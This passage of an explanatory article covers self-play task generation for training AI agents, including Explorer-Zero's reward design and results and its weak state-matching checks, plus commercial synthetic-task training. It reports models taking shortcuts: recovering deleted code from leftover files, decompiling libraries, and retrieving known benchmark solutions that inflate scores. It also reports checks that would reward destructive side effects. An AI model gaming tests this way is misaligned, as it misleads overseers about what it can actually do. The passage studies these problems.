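Explorer-Zero's proposer earns 1 − |2p̂ − 1| for difficulty, where p̂ is the share of eight attempts that fully succeed. This formula, taken from R-Zero, gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. Rewarding the proposer with 1 minus the solve rate, and nothing when every attempt fails, favours harder tasks, with the highest expected reward at a solve rate of about 26%. If attempts are scored 1 or 0, all eight would get the same score about 9% of the time at that rate, leaving the solver nothing to learn from, compared with 0.8% of the time at one half. Either target is workable, and partial credit matters mostly for tasks that turn out much harder than intended.

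The proposer also earns 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. In the plate example, it used five kinds of action (going somewhere, opening, taking, cooling and moving) and declared one subtask, which adds up to 1.8. It can earn at most 1 for difficulty. Using one more kind of action adds as much reward as improving the solve rate from 35% to 50%, so the reward strongly favors tasks with many subtasks and kinds of action.

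Some measurements suggest that the tasks did not just accumulate irrelevant steps. On AppWorld, when the proposer could declare subtasks, a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task. Later tasks also more often used information from one step in another, such as looking up an address and then ordering something to it. But the share of tasks involving more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, although the prompt describes such tasks as the most valuable.

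### Explorer-Zero's results

The table gives success rates in percent. The models tested on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a simulated house for science experiments) had 4 billion parameters, and those tested on AppWorld had 30 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
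| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-made tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

Explorer-Zero's strongest self-play rival, Self-Challenging, has a model write both a task and a program to check it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as one model switching from challenger to executor. In the comparison, the model that wrote the tasks never changed. Explorer-Zero beat Self-Challenging by 18.67 points on ALFWorld, 7.23 on ScienceWorld and 7.74 on AppWorld.

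R-Zero had no recorded state to compare with, so Liu and colleagues compared each attempt with the final state that most of the solver's attempts reached. R-Zero did worst of the three self-play methods in every test, and on ALFWorld it barely improved on the untrained model.

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of the score from training on human-made tasks. Both scores are averages over four attempts at each test task, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 1.8 points, so the gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. The gaps on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld were wider.

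Self-play before training on human-made tasks also helped, adding 13.63 points on ScienceWorld and 6.55 on AppWorld. The models that did self-play first got 200 extra training steps, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from self-play and how much from longer training. They do show that self-made tasks are useful even when human-made ones are available.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions with some parts removed to find out which ones helped. The version whose proposer wrote tasks without acting, with the most common final state as the reference, scored 29.46% on AppWorld. Having the proposer act first raised the score to 45.83%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the scoring, so the last gain doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

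Nobody wrote Explorer-Zero's training tasks, but people built the simulators, and the prompts include descriptions of good tasks for the proposer. One suggestion in the ALFWorld prompt is to heat an apple and put it on the countertop.

### What a matching state leaves out

The proposer has already reached the recorded state, so the task must be possible. A program compares the solver's final state with the recorded one, so no model has to judge whether the solver succeeded. But a match only shows that the parts of the state the program compares are the same.

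The instruction may leave out something that the state includes. In one AppWorld example, the proposer empties an Amazon cart and creates a reminder in the Inbox project of a to-do app. Its final instruction gives the reminder's title and date but doesn't mention the Inbox. A solver that put the reminder in another project would be following the instruction but would probably fail the check.

The check can also miss side effects. On AppWorld, it compares only the apps that the proposer changed and that the instruction mentions. A solver that made the right Spotify playlist but also deleted everything in the to-do app would earn full marks. The program also doesn't test whether anyone would want the task done. In the example, the proposer empties a shopping cart to change the app's state, without any request from its owner.

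Checkpoints have similar problems. In a Spotify example, the proposer declared three subtasks: logging in, looking through the user's music, and creating a playlist with relevant songs. It declared the last one before adding any songs, so the recorded state was an empty playlist, and a solver could earn full marks without adding any songs. The prompt also forbids counting a login as a subtask, but the filter let this one through.

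These flaws affect the model's training but not the success rates in the table, which use the benchmarks' own criteria. Liu and colleagues note that their check measures whether a task is complete, not whether it is safe or appropriate, and they recommend restrictions and human oversight for real use. The method also needs an environment that can be reset to its starting state, which rules out most of the live web.

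### Self-made tasks in commercial models

By 2026, companies were training large coding models on synthetic tasks much like Meta's. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters and about 800,000 tasks made by using models and fixed rules to plant bugs in existing projects. The team kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing the change fixed them. Unlike Wei and colleagues, the team also hid the tests that exposed the bug from the model solving the task. But the pipeline is fixed, and nothing rewards the bug-planting models for setting useful problems.

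Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In some, an agent deletes a feature from a project while keeping the rest working, and the model has to rebuild the feature until the tests pass. This closely resembles Meta's method, but Cursor doesn't say in the announcement whether the model being trained also did the deleting.

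The model found ways to skip much of the reasoning. In one case it found a leftover file from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing library. These solutions correctly passed the tests because the rebuilt features worked, but the tests could not detect the shortcuts. Cursor found these cases by using AI agents to monitor the training.

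The same shortcut can inflate benchmark scores. Cursor separately found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor sealed off the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Deleting the version history, as Wei and colleagues did, therefore looks sensible, though the leftover files show that a model can still find the answer in other ways.

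Cursor also relies on its users to help decide which kinds of repair its model should learn, although tests can check whether a repair works. A summary of a 2026 conference talk by AI Engineer describes a loop in which user feedback and online usage data shape the company's evaluations and its harder training problems.
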